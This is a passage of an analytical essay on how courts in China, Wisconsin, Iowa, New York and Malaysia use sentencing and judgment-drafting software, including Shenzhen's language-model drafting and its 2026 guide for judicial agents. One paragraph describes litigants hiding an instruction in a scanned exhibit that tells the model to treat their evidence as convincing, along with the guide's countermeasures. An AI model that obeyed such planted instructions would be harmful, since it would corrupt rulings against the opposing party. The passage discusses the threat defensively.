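National figures do not show how many judges receive warnings or what they do next, and a count of courts with software would not show this either. Xu and colleagues explain that courts at different levels must fund their systems separately, so most courts build and run their own. Guo and Yang (2025) likewise describe courts and prosecutors' offices across the country developing their own platforms in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice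 names a dozen tools in *China*, an entry in its atlas of justice technology, though some of them belong to the police. It lists their scope as nationwide and finds that training is neither mandatory nor systematic. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that dozens more cities will adopt a system piloted in Shenzhen, so more courts will soon have such tools.

Judges disliked the crude matches of the 2018 national system, and they may well be ignoring or evading poor recommendations now. China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Judges Search for Similar Cases* (2020) describes the search as unfamiliar and challenging for judges, which could lead a busy judge either to rely on the software's list or to skip it. Judges may also satisfy the system's metrics only superficially. If the software compares only the figure for the injury, the judge in the violin teacher's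 case might award 60,000 yuan for the injury and add 30,000 under lost earnings. She might also choose search terms that bring up a case involving a musician.

Lim and Akdemir call this kind of behaviour "underexamined", and there is little direct evidence of it. Luo describes judges working backwards from the recommended outcome to find precedents that support it. No court appears to have published how many warnings its software raises or what share of drafts judges change afterwards, so nobody outside the courts can calculate an override rate.

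Judges have incentives to follow the suggested sentencing range. According to Lim and Akdemir, Chinese courts evaluate judges on measures that include how many cases they close, how often appeal courts reverse them, and how closely they follow guidance from higher courts. A judge may therefore follow the range to protect her career, even if she doubts the software. A case-level explanation could help a judge who trusts a bad match too much, but it would do little for one who knows the match is bad and follows it anyway.

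### Shanghai's 206 system

Prosecutors' use of AI is better documented, at least in Shanghai. The technology company iFlytek worked with courts, prosecutors and police to develop the 206 system, which is software for criminal cases. Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant* reports the system's first formal use in a courtroom, where it displayed evidence on command and transcribed speech. The system also checks whether evidence meets set standards and flags gaps.

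*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes how the system produces sentencing suggestions. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and a model trained on past verdicts finds similar cases and recommends an outcome. The model uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. For a thief who returned the stolen goods, this could be an improvement on software that has no field for recording the return, because a shopkeeper who got everything back may be more willing to forgive him.

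In data that Wu and Lin obtained from Shanghai's prosecutors, cases with AI assistance took 23% less time to complete. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing proposals that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. These are among the few figures on the effects of such tools in China, and they look encouraging at first glance.

Wu and Lin's figures do not show that the software improved the proposals, because prosecutors may have used it more often in simple cases. Suppose judges accept 80% of proposals in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If simple cases made up 86% of the AI-assisted group, judges would accept 0.86 × 80 + 0.14 × 50 = 75.8% of its proposals. If they made up 52% of the other group, judges would accept 0.52 × 80 + 0.48 × 50 = 65.6%. These hypothetical mixes produce exactly the two rates Wu and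 Lin report, even though the software has no effect in this example. Simple cases also finish sooner, so the same imbalance could explain some or all of the time saved.

Agreement could also rise because the 206 system serves both prosecutors and judges. If both see a recommendation of 14 months, the prosecutor may propose 14 months and the judge may accept it because it matches the recommendation on her own screen. The acceptance rate would then partly reflect their use of the same software.

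Even a real increase in acceptance would not show that the proposals were better. A model trained on past verdicts predicts what judges usually do. If Shanghai's judges had always sentenced thieves two months too harshly, they would accept a proposal that copied the error more often than one that corrected it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the general point that a tool can outperform judges when tested alone and still not improve their decisions when they receive its advice. Observational data also don't show what would have happened in the same case without the software. To measure the software's effect, prosecutors could randomly assign cases to AI support and withhold the software's recommendation from the judge. Experienced lawyers could then rate the proposals without knowing which ones had AI support.

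Wu and Lin are cautious about the system. In their fieldwork, they found anchoring among prosecutors, who struggled to depart from the recommended sentence once they had seen it, even when the facts called for a different one. Anchoring could by itself produce high acceptance, because a sentence close to the typical past one will seldom surprise a judge. The journal article behind this work, *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025), also identifies problems with how officials use the system and with the accuracy of its outputs.

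They also found that the system makes it easier to avoid blame. After a bad sentence, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer can each blame one another or the algorithm. This gives officials another reason to follow a recommendation, because an official who departs from a good one has no one to share the blame with.

Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and cannot challenge its algorithms, which the companies protect as trade secrets. They often do not know that the prosecutor is using it. Their clients, however, may hear its output in plea negotiations. Most Chinese criminal cases (87%, according to Wu and Lin) now go through a procedure that offers leniency in return for a guilty plea. A prosecutor may tell the defendant that the AI predicts three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now.

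A defendant may be worse off seeing a predicted sentence he cannot examine than never seeing it. If the prosecutor has wrongly entered a second conviction, the prediction will be too high, and the defendant may plead guilty to avoid a sentence he was never likely to receive.

Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before consulting the AI, and that the defence should have access to the tools. An initial opinion would reduce the judge's anchoring on the AI's output, but it would come too late for a defendant who has already accepted a deal. Access would help him more directly, because his lawyer could remove the false conviction and run the prediction again.

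### Whether an override that needs defending is still free

A judge who must justify a departure to court leadership before she can proceed does not fully control the result, although she is responsible for it. Whether the violin teacher gets 90,000 yuan depends partly on someone who never heard her evidence and who has influence over the judge's career. Justifying the departure also takes time. For a difference of 5,000 yuan, the judge may decide that the argument is not worth having, even if she is sure she is right.

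There is still a serious case for requiring judges to justify departures, because unexplained departures harm litigants too. If the judge had awarded the teacher 15,000 yuan where similar claimants received 50,000, the teacher would want to know why, and the range would be her best evidence on appeal. Some American judges must also give reasons when they depart from a bail recommendation. Stating the reason can also help a judge see whether she has a good one, such as the end of a musician's career, or simply liked the claimant.

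These are good arguments for making judges give reasons, but the reasons need not go to court leadership in private. A judge could explain in the judgment itself that 90,000 yuan is right because the claimant played the violin for a living. Writing that sentence would discipline her just as much, and the rider could dispute it on appeal. For this to work, the parties would also need to see the range she departed from. Court leaders could still look for corruption by reading the judgments afterwards, but they would catch a bribe later than by checking drafts, and the delay would harm the losing side in that case.

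According to Luo, some Chinese judges now need their superiors to accept their explanation before they can override a recommendation. This means they are asking for permission, whereas a judge who only has to explain an override is still free to make it.

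## Shenzhen: the judge decides first and a language model drafts the reasons

In Shenzhen, the judge decides the case first, and a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to write new text) then drafts the reasons for her decision. The system is not supposed to suggest a result, so she should have no recommended sentence or award to defer to. The draft is still a recommendation, however, and it supplies the reasons that the parties and the appeal court will read.

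### What the system does

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which supervises the city's district courts, launched the system for civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. The developers divided the work of judging into five stages and 85 procedures and looked for places in each where software could help, according to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (Wu, 2026), a newspaper report on the court's September 2026 white paper. The system now covers more than 90% of case types. By the end of August 2026, it had assisted in over 700,000 cases and drafted 678,000 documents.

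In a dispute over an unpaid loan, the system checks the lender's filing. It then reads the electronic file, extracts the parties, dates, amounts and evidence, lists the points in dispute and prepares an outline for the hearing. During the hearing it compares what the two sides say. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* quotes a senior judge, Fu Luqi, who said that in one case the system had spotted inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates. She asked about them and resolved a long-running dispute in a single hearing. After a hearing, the system drafts the judgment. Preparing a document now takes less than five minutes instead of an hour, according to the same report.

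For common contract or family disputes, the system also predicts how hard it will be to reach a settlement and gives the mediator relevant law and typical cases, according to Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), in *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*.

The Supreme People's Court launched its own legal language model, Faxin, in late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2025). The model shares its name with the platform that shows judges similar cases and ranges. Courts in Shenzhen and Shanghai are among the model's users.

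### The order of work

In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe how the Shenzhen court uses the model in three steps. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Official accounts agree, and in Wu's the judge settles the facts, the law and the result before the model starts drafting.

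Liu and Li expect judges to keep deciding first however good the models become, because judges, not machines, are accountable for judgments. But accountability doesn't seem to require that order, since a judge who read the model's proposed result first and adopted it would be just as accountable. Chinese judges who receive a sentence range before deciding are already in that position. The order in Shenzhen depends on how the court built its software, which it could change.

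### What deciding first protects

Under the Shenzhen sequence, the judge in the theft case would enter nine months before any software proposed a figure. No recommendation of 14 months would influence her towards a longer sentence, and she would not have to justify departing from one. She could give the returned goods as much weight as she thought right, whether or not the software had a field for them.

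The protection is incomplete because, long before the judge decides, the software has summarised the file and identified what the parties disagree about. If the summary leaves out the returned goods and she does not read the file herself, she may decide on nearly the same information as a machine would. For this reason, Li Bin, a lawyer quoted by Caixin Global, warns judges against relying on AI summaries. The system also retrieves judgments in similar cases. If it showed her forty theft cases with sentences of 12 to 16 months, they would probably anchor her about as strongly as an explicit suggestion of 14 months.

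### What the reasons may lose

A judge who has a language model draft her reasons loses the chance to discover, while writing, that she cannot justify her first impression. The Supreme Court of Canada valued that chance.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and her first view is wrong in 100 of them. If she writes the reasons herself, she notices in 40 of those 100 cases that the reasons do not hold together and changes the result, which leaves 60 errors. If a model writes the reasons, the draft reads smoothly and she notices only 10 of the errors. That leaves 90, or 50% more, although the model never suggested a result. These numbers are invented, and the real difference could be much smaller, or the model's drafts could even lead to fewer errors.

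The example depends on wrong decisions being harder to justify in writing than right ones. They often are for a judge who knows the file, but a language model can write equally respectable paragraphs for nine months and for 14. A persuasive draft is evidence for a decision only if it is more likely to appear when the decision is right than when it is wrong. If it is equally likely in both cases, reading it should not change the judge's confidence.

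Liu and Li worry that the judge will be more confident. Drawing on behavioural research, they propose that the exchange may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what she already believed. Their experiment with real judges gave what they call "mixed evidence". The danger is therefore plausible but not established, and the evidence for it comes more from how people behave in other settings than from how judges behaved in this one. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu said, "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". He thinks this convenience may reduce self-reflection, though he also believes that courts can benefit from AI.

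The drafted reasons can also mislead the parties. Suppose the judge in the violin teacher's case awards 60,000 yuan instead of 90,000 because she thinks the teacher exaggerated her injury, but she enters little more than the figure. To justify the figure, the model writes that the medical reports do not establish a permanent loss. The teacher pays for a new medical report and appeals. The new report addresses an issue that did not concern the judge, and the teacher has no chance to respond to the judge's belief that she exaggerated.

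Researchers doubt that language models report their own reasoning accurately. In Shenzhen, the model has to report the judge's reasoning, and it has only what she typed. If she enters "claimant not credible about her playing, because she performed in March", the model only has to put her reasoning into prose, but if she enters just "60,000", the model has to produce the reasoning itself. In Wu's account, the judge supplies findings on facts and law, which is much closer to the first example. The court's published figures don't show how closely judges follow this practice on a busy day, which is the most important thing to know about the system.

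An appeal court would struggle to tell the two judges apart. The single sentence of reasons in *Sheppard* was obviously generic, but a language model given the same file and the word "guilty" would have drafted reasons of suitable length covering the stolen windows, the former girlfriend and her credibility, whether or not the judge had considered them.

This makes some of the court's best results hard to interpret. According to the white paper, the appeal rate has fallen by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts change judgments or send them back has fallen by 65%. Those figures could result from better decisions, or from equally good decisions with more convincing reasons. The white paper also attributes part of the improvement to changes in management, specialisation and staff motivation. Appeal rates fell nationally in 2025 too, by 2.4 percentage points according to the Supreme People's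 Court.

### Judges have always had help

The Shenzhen system can be defended as doing a clerk's work faster. In many courts a clerk drafts the judgment after the judge has announced or privately settled the result, the judge edits it, and nobody regards the reasons as a sham. Some American judges now give part of that work to software. One of them, writing in Judicature, describes testing generative AI in chambers to summarise evidence and draft factual findings. On this defence, the judge's duty to read the draft properly is unchanged.

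The comparison with clerks is a good one, and it shows that judges need not write every word themselves. But a clerk who has read the file, and may have attended the hearing, can tell the judge that she cannot justify the decision in writing. Her professional pride gives her some reason to object rather than defend a bad argument. Her draft also takes hours or days, during which the judge may reconsider. A model that produces a draft in five minutes removes that delay, and unless someone has designed it to object, it will usually produce what the judge asked for.

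Clerks sometimes hesitate to object because they are junior and depend on the judge for their careers. These pressures don't apply to software, so a court could in principle use it to raise objections that a clerk would withhold. Judge Fu's loan case shows that the Shenzhen system can already raise awkward points before a decision. The court could extend this by having the model also draft the best reasons for the losing side and showing the judge both drafts. If they were equally convincing, she would learn that the quality of the prose was no reason to trust her result. If the losing side's draft was better, she would have reason to reconsider.

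### The 2026 guide to judicial agents

The Shenzhen court has since moved on to agents, which are programs that plan a task and carry out its steps, using other software as needed. A judge could tell an agent to "generate the judgment" and leave it to assess the evidence, find the facts and choose the law, as well as draft the reasons.

*司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions, May 2026) treats this as the first danger of the technology and warns that the core of judging could become "hollowed out" (空心化). Liu, who studied the court's system, is one of the guide's two drafters. The rules therefore have an informed author, but the main academic study of the system comes partly from someone who works with the court.

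The guide forbids giving any decision-making power to an agent. The judge must expressly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and what the result is. Developers must use technical means to stop agents from offering "adjudication suggestions" (裁判建议) or one-click conclusions, and the system should block requests for them. An agent that works through several steps must stop at every key decision point until a person confirms.

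These rules are much stricter than the Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions, which let judges use AI results as a reference. Under the guide, an agent that suggested 14 months for the thief would break the rules even if the judge could reject the suggestion. But the guide has less authority than the Opinions. It offers principles to judges and developers and sets no penalty for ignoring them.

In routine cases, it will be hard to separate helping the judge from suggesting a decision. Wu reports that some of the court's newer agents perform "legal calculation" for particular types of dispute. If a borrower took 100,000 yuan at 12% simple interest a year and paid nothing for 18 months, the agent can work out that he owes 118,000 yuan, which is also the judgment. That is harmless when nobody disputes the inputs. But if the borrower says he repaid 20,000 yuan and the lender says that payment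 was for a different debt, the agent must choose a version before it can calculate what is owed. An agent that followed the guide would stop and ask the judge.

The ban might also block useful drafts of reasons for the losing side, since a strict reader could call them adjudication suggestions. A sensible exception would allow such drafts once the judge has recorded her own decision.

The guide also tries to prevent manipulation by litigants, who could hide an instruction in a scanned exhibit telling the model to treat their evidence as convincing. It therefore forbids, in principle, giving agents raw case documents as direct input. Software must first extract the contents into a structured form, and people must guard against fake statutes and invented cases in the parties' filings. The precaution is reasonable, but extraction into a fixed structure can omit relevant facts, as happened when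 the theft software had no place for the returned goods.

The guide presents litigants both as people whom courts could serve more flexibly and as possible attackers. It requires a log of everything an agent does, but it does not require anyone to tell the parties that a model drafted the reasons or to show them what the judge entered.

### One click in Kunshan

A judge in Kunshan generated over 70% of a draft judgment with one click in a case about whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe. The software had already highlighted that question for her. She told CGTN that the language still needed work, but "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory".

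The judge's remark suggests that the software supplied the outcome, since she would have little reason to find it satisfactory if she had entered it herself. But the news report is too short to be sure, and she may have been speaking loosely. If the software did supply the outcome, it offered the sort of one-click conclusion that the Shenzhen guide prohibits. Luo's account of "multiple-choice justice", in another report from Jiangsu, the province where Kunshan lies, also suggests that software was supplying outcomes.

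What the judge has committed to beforehand matters more than the number of clicks. A Shenzhen judge may also get her draft with one click, and the guide permits this if she has already decided the points the draft covers.

### Three cases per working day

A judge can confirm a decision point in a second, and a judge short of time may spend no longer on it. Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. Zheng reports that this was also 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) gives a national average of 354 for 2024.

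China's labour ministry (2025), in *关于职工全年月平均工作时间和工资折算问题的通知*, counts 248 eight-hour working days in a year. On that basis, the average Shenzhen judge closed three cases per working day in 2025, up from two in 2024. The time available for each case fell from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes, and some of that goes to meetings, training and leave. If judges had to confirm the evidence, the facts, the law and the result separately in every case, the average judge would have to make 12 confirmations a day.

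These figures do not show whether judges now spend less time on the decision itself. The time spent on the average case fell by 80 minutes. If the system cut the drafting of one document from an hour to five minutes, that would save 55 minutes, and faster file reading could easily save the other 25. According to the white paper, some files that used to take a full day to organise now take tens of minutes. Judges could therefore be spending as long as ever on the decision, or half as long, with the same average saving.

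The figure of 744 per judge covers every kind of case the courts closed, so it is not the number of judgments each judge wrote. Nationally, 29% of the cases closed in 2025 were enforcement cases, in which the court mostly makes people comply with earlier decisions.

The number of drafts is a better guide to how much a judge has to review. The system had drafted 160,000 judgments by March 2025, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat, and 678,000 documents by the end of August 2026, an increase of about 30,000 a month. The city's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025, which at 744 per judge implies about 1,040 judges. The average judge therefore received some 29 drafts a month, or 1.4 per working day, and fewer if the later count includes documents simpler than judgments. Most judges could read one or two drafts a day with care, but some may approve many at once, such as 15 loan judgments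 in an afternoon.

The size of the increase is uncertain. During the system's first year, Newsgd reported that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges and over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge. The court's later figures imply only 495 per judge for 2024. The two sources may count judges differently, or one may count cases received and the other cases closed. In 2025, China's courts also began registering cases before trying to mediate them, whereas they used to register a case only if mediation failed. The Supreme People's Court excluded successfully mediated cases from its national figures to keep the two years comparable. If Shenzhen did not do the same, part of its increase comes from counting a type of case that the 2024 figure left out.

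The court could answer most of these questions from its own records, because the system logs the judge's decision points and operations. It could publish how long judges usually take to approve a draft and how much of the text they change. The most informative figure would be how often judges change a decision after reading the reasons drafted for it, because if they almost never do, the reasons no longer serve as a check on the decisions.

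### Taking the system to other courts

Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the legislature in March 2026 that AI must stay assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Both points were already in the 2022 Opinions, and neither determines whether a judge decides before or after seeing the AI's output. A court could show every judge a recommended sentence before she decided and still truthfully describe its software as assistive.

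Having the judge decide first matters more now that the software is spreading to dozens more cities. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has built the Shenzhen functions into the national case-handling platform and that 23 courts in 11 provinces are trying them out. AsiaNews raises the concern that other places lack Shenzhen's technology companies and its staff with both legal and technical skills. A shared platform would spare those places from building the software, but they would still lack the experience of Shenzhen's courts, where 40 judges helped develop it and more than 300 helped test it.

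Other courts may also find it harder to make sure the judge decides before the model drafts. A judge needs to know the law well to spot the errors in a fluent draft. In regions where many judges lack formal legal education, a judge may be less able to do this and more inclined to want a suggested result. If the court also compares her draft with past cases and asks her to justify any departure from them, she has a reason to look up the usual figure before she enters her own.

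## Wisconsin's secret risk score and Malaysia's disclosed sentencing suggestion

A Chinese defendant may never learn that software advised his judge, but Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sent to prison, knew. He had the same copy of his risk score as the judge and a list of answers about his criminal record, but not the formula that turned the answers into a score, because the company that sold the tool treated the formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that judges could consider such a score anyway. A court in the Malaysian state of Sabah showed the result more openly, displaying a suggested sentence on a large screen, but it told the defence little about how the software had reached that suggestion.

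### The sentence and the score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting, alleging that he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still take them into account.

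The judge ordered a presentence report, which gives the court background on an offender. It came with an assessment from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

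Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. It violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, he said, because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. He also argued that it violated his right to an individual sentence, because COMPAS works from group data, and his right not to receive a sentence based on his gender, because COMPAS takes gender into account. His expert witness added that judges did not know which state's offenders the tool compared a defendant with.

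### What the court allowed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. On accuracy, it said the case differed from earlier ones in which the defence had never seen the report the judge used. Loomis had seen 21 questions and answers about his past, including how many times police had arrested him (12) and how often he had gone back into custody while on parole (five or more). He could correct a wrong answer, or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

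The court agreed that a sentence determined by a group score would raise a constitutional problem. But it thought a score considered alongside other factors gave a judge fuller information about the individual. It noted that the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The court also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both sexes.

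Under the ruling, a judge may use a score to help divert a low-risk offender from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

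Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits in writing, together with five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool ranks a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
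- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study validating it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

The line between permitted and forbidden uses is hard to apply. When the choice is between probation and prison, deciding that a man is too dangerous for probation amounts to deciding to imprison him. The trial judge had named the score among his reasons for imprisoning Loomis. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was satisfied because the judge later explained that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. But a judge could sincerely say this even if the score had anchored his decision. Loomis's lawyer did not help the case by conceding that he wouldn't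 have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

The requirement of independent grounds has a similar weakness. The trial judge said that COMPAS reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's history. But the score is based largely on criminal history, so he may have counted the same arrests twice. To that extent, the score would not have independently confirmed his conclusion. Without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs, nobody could tell how much the score added to what the judge already knew.

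### Checking the answers without the weights

Access to the answers would have helped Loomis most if one of them had been wrong, but he still could not have worked out how much the error changed his score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a weighted sum, in which each fact adds or subtracts a set amount. Suppose the report had listed 12 arrests when the true number was 9. If each arrest adds *w* points, the total is too high by 3*w*. Loomis could prove that the report counted three arrests too many, but he would not know *w*. If his total was two points above the line for "high risk", correcting the mistake would leave him high risk if *w* was 0.1, but not if *w* was 1.

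The corrections department could solve this problem without revealing the formula by rerunning the tool with the right number and reporting the new score, but the court did not require this. Rerunning the tool would not help, though, when the answers are right and the defendant objects to how the tool uses them.

The argument over gender was a complaint of that kind, and because COMPAS's method was secret, neither side could be sure how it used gender. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, which would raise his score. The State replied that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. If men have higher raw scores on average, ranking a man only against other men makes him look less dangerous than ranking him against everyone, so if the State was right, Loomis may have been objecting to a feature that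 helped him.

The court also seems to have known less about the tool than the corrections department did. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a Wisconsin Department of Corrections notice issued six months before the ruling, announced that new assessments would rank offenders only against Wisconsin offenders of the same sex. The comparison group for the main version contained 76,776 assessments. Loomis's older score had used a national group drawn from six other states, and the court required future reports to warn of that national sample even though the department had already stopped using it. The other half of the warning, about validation, still applied, because ranking someone against Wisconsin offenders does not show whether those who rank high go on to reoffend more often, which is what a validation study tests.

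Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without explanation. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Northpointe had an interest in defending its product, but the court could have allowed for that.

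### What a caution can tell a judge

The cautions give a judge reasons to doubt a score but no way to work out how much to discount it. A judge who reads that Wisconsin has not validated the tool, and then sees a score of 8, cannot tell whether to treat it as a 7, a 5 or an 8. Suppose the report also showed, to use invented figures, that 60 of every 100 people with that score reoffended within three years in the national sample, but only 40 of every 100 in Wisconsin. She would then know what an 8 meant in her court. Calculating the real figures would require only records of scores and later offences, so Northpointe's trade secrets would not prevent it.

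The caution about minority offenders is even harder to act on. Even if the judge knew the size of the error, adjusting a score because of a defendant's race could violate due process. In EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Danielle Citron objected more broadly that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If she is right, judges may believe the cautions and still give the score too much weight.

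Abrahamson joined the majority but would also have required trial judges to evaluate on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. A judge can silently ignore a warning, but this requirement would produce reasons that an appeal court could review. For instance, the judge in Loomis's case would have had to explain what the score added to the criminal history it was largely based on. Busy judges might still paste in a standard paragraph, especially if they knew as little about COMPAS as the state's highest court did.

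### Whether accuracy figures are enough

Defenders of the ruling can argue that accuracy matters more than access to the formula. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help. Likewise, Loomis would have needed a study of thousands of scored offenders, not the weights, to learn whether COMPAS predicts well. This is a good argument for testing such tools, and several states had tested COMPAS. A 2012 New York study found 71% accuracy. A 2007 California review found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general scale met the conventional standard, with a value of 0.70, but that the violence scale did not. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited much of this research but said it could not judge how reliable the research was.

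Even sound statistics would not give a sentencing judge all the information she needs. The predictive accuracy of such tools is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5, and a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks about three in ten of these pairs wrongly. In the larger studies of sentencing tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cover, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

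The AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people by risk. A tool that put two groups' chances of reoffending at 40% and 80%, when the true figures were 20% and 40%, would have the same AUC as one that got both right. A judge deciding whether a man can safely live in the community needs to know whether the estimates are accurate. A calibration test checks this by comparing predicted chances with actual outcomes, but few validation studies report one. Both measures describe groups, so neither can show that the clerk entered one defendant's arrests correctly.

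Secret formulas are also probably not much more accurate than public ones. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests did as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, courts could use a score with a public formula, as many American bail courts do, and lose little accuracy.

### Later rulings in Iowa and New York

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017 (Brookings, *Algorithms and sentencing*), so the Wisconsin ruling stands. In its 2025 fiscal year, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections was still using COMPAS to assess people from intake onwards.

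Iowa's courts have mostly avoided the constitutional question. In *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court held that Gordon could not raise his due process argument for the first time on appeal. A lower appeal court had earlier ruled against the sentencing judge's use of risk tools because no statute or rule specifically authorised it. The Supreme Court disposed of two similar challenges in the same week.

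A defendant who did object at sentencing fared no better in the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024). Demetrias Martin was serving 25 years for robbery when a change in the law required a judge to decide again how much of the sentence he must serve before he could seek parole, from 50% (12.5 years) to 70% (17.5 years). The judge had to consider a "validated risk assessment" under the statute. Martin's report covered the assessment in one paragraph, which rated him a high risk for violent reoffending but gave no questions, answers or weights. He therefore had less information about his assessment than Loomis had.

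Martin's lawyer objected that he could not respond to a bare conclusion. The trial judge partly agreed and gave the assessment minimal weight because she did not know which factors it used either. She set the minimum at 70%, mainly because of the crime's effect on the victim and the community. The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider an assessment if the defendant had notice of it and presents no evidence of "actual unsoundness". Martin's lawyer had received the report two months earlier and could have called its author as a witness, asked for more time or filed a written denial.

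The court had a point, since the presentence report's author could probably have produced Martin's answers. But such an author may know no more about the formula than the judge, and a defendant can hardly prove a flaw in a method that nobody has shown him. The trial judge's response was sensible, though outsiders can't check how little weight "minimal" meant. Even when a defendant knows an input, a challenge to the score can fail. In March 2025, the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld the use of a score that counted a man's unemployment before prison, although he now had a job in prison.

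In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York showed that outsiders can examine COMPAS without it being made public. The case concerned parole for people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had committed his crime by the age of 13 and had a high score for violent felony. The prisoners alleged that COMPAS sometimes treats youth as increasing risk, and argued that the Constitution required the parole board to treat it as reducing culpability. Checking that the form records a prisoner's age correctly would not show how COMPAS uses it.

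The court ordered Northpointe to hand over the statistical models for two of its scales and the data behind them. Only eight named lawyers and any expert whom the company or the court approved could see the material. Northpointe objected to the prisoners' expert, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, because she was a prominent critic of COMPAS. It argued that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". The court allowed her access. She had never worked for a competitor, and she had agreed to keep the material confidential.

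This arrangement would have answered much of Loomis's first argument, and European law also limits what companies can withhold as trade secrets. But the New York prisoners had a large civil lawsuit and an expert, which few defendants have at a sentencing hearing, and they could not see the material themselves. Disclosing the method would also have done little for most of them. Northpointe pointed out that every named prisoner except Delima had a favourable score when the board refused him parole. Those prisoners needed to know why the board had overridden their scores more than how the tool had calculated them.

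### A suggested sentence on a courtroom screen

The Malaysian tool recommends a sentence directly. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems for the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. According to SoyaCincau (2020), it drew on cases from 2014 to 2019 and at first covered only rape and drug possession. David Wong, then the states' chief judge, said it would make sentences more consistent and save magistrates from looking up past cases during a hearing.

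A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, first used the tool in February 2020 to sentence two men for possessing methamphetamine. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reports that a recommendation appeared on the court's computers and a huge screen. For Christopher Divingson Moinol, who had 0.16 grams, the tool recommended nine months, and the magistrate imposed nine. For Denis Modili, who had 0.01 grams, it recommended ten months, but she gave him 12 to deter would-be offenders.

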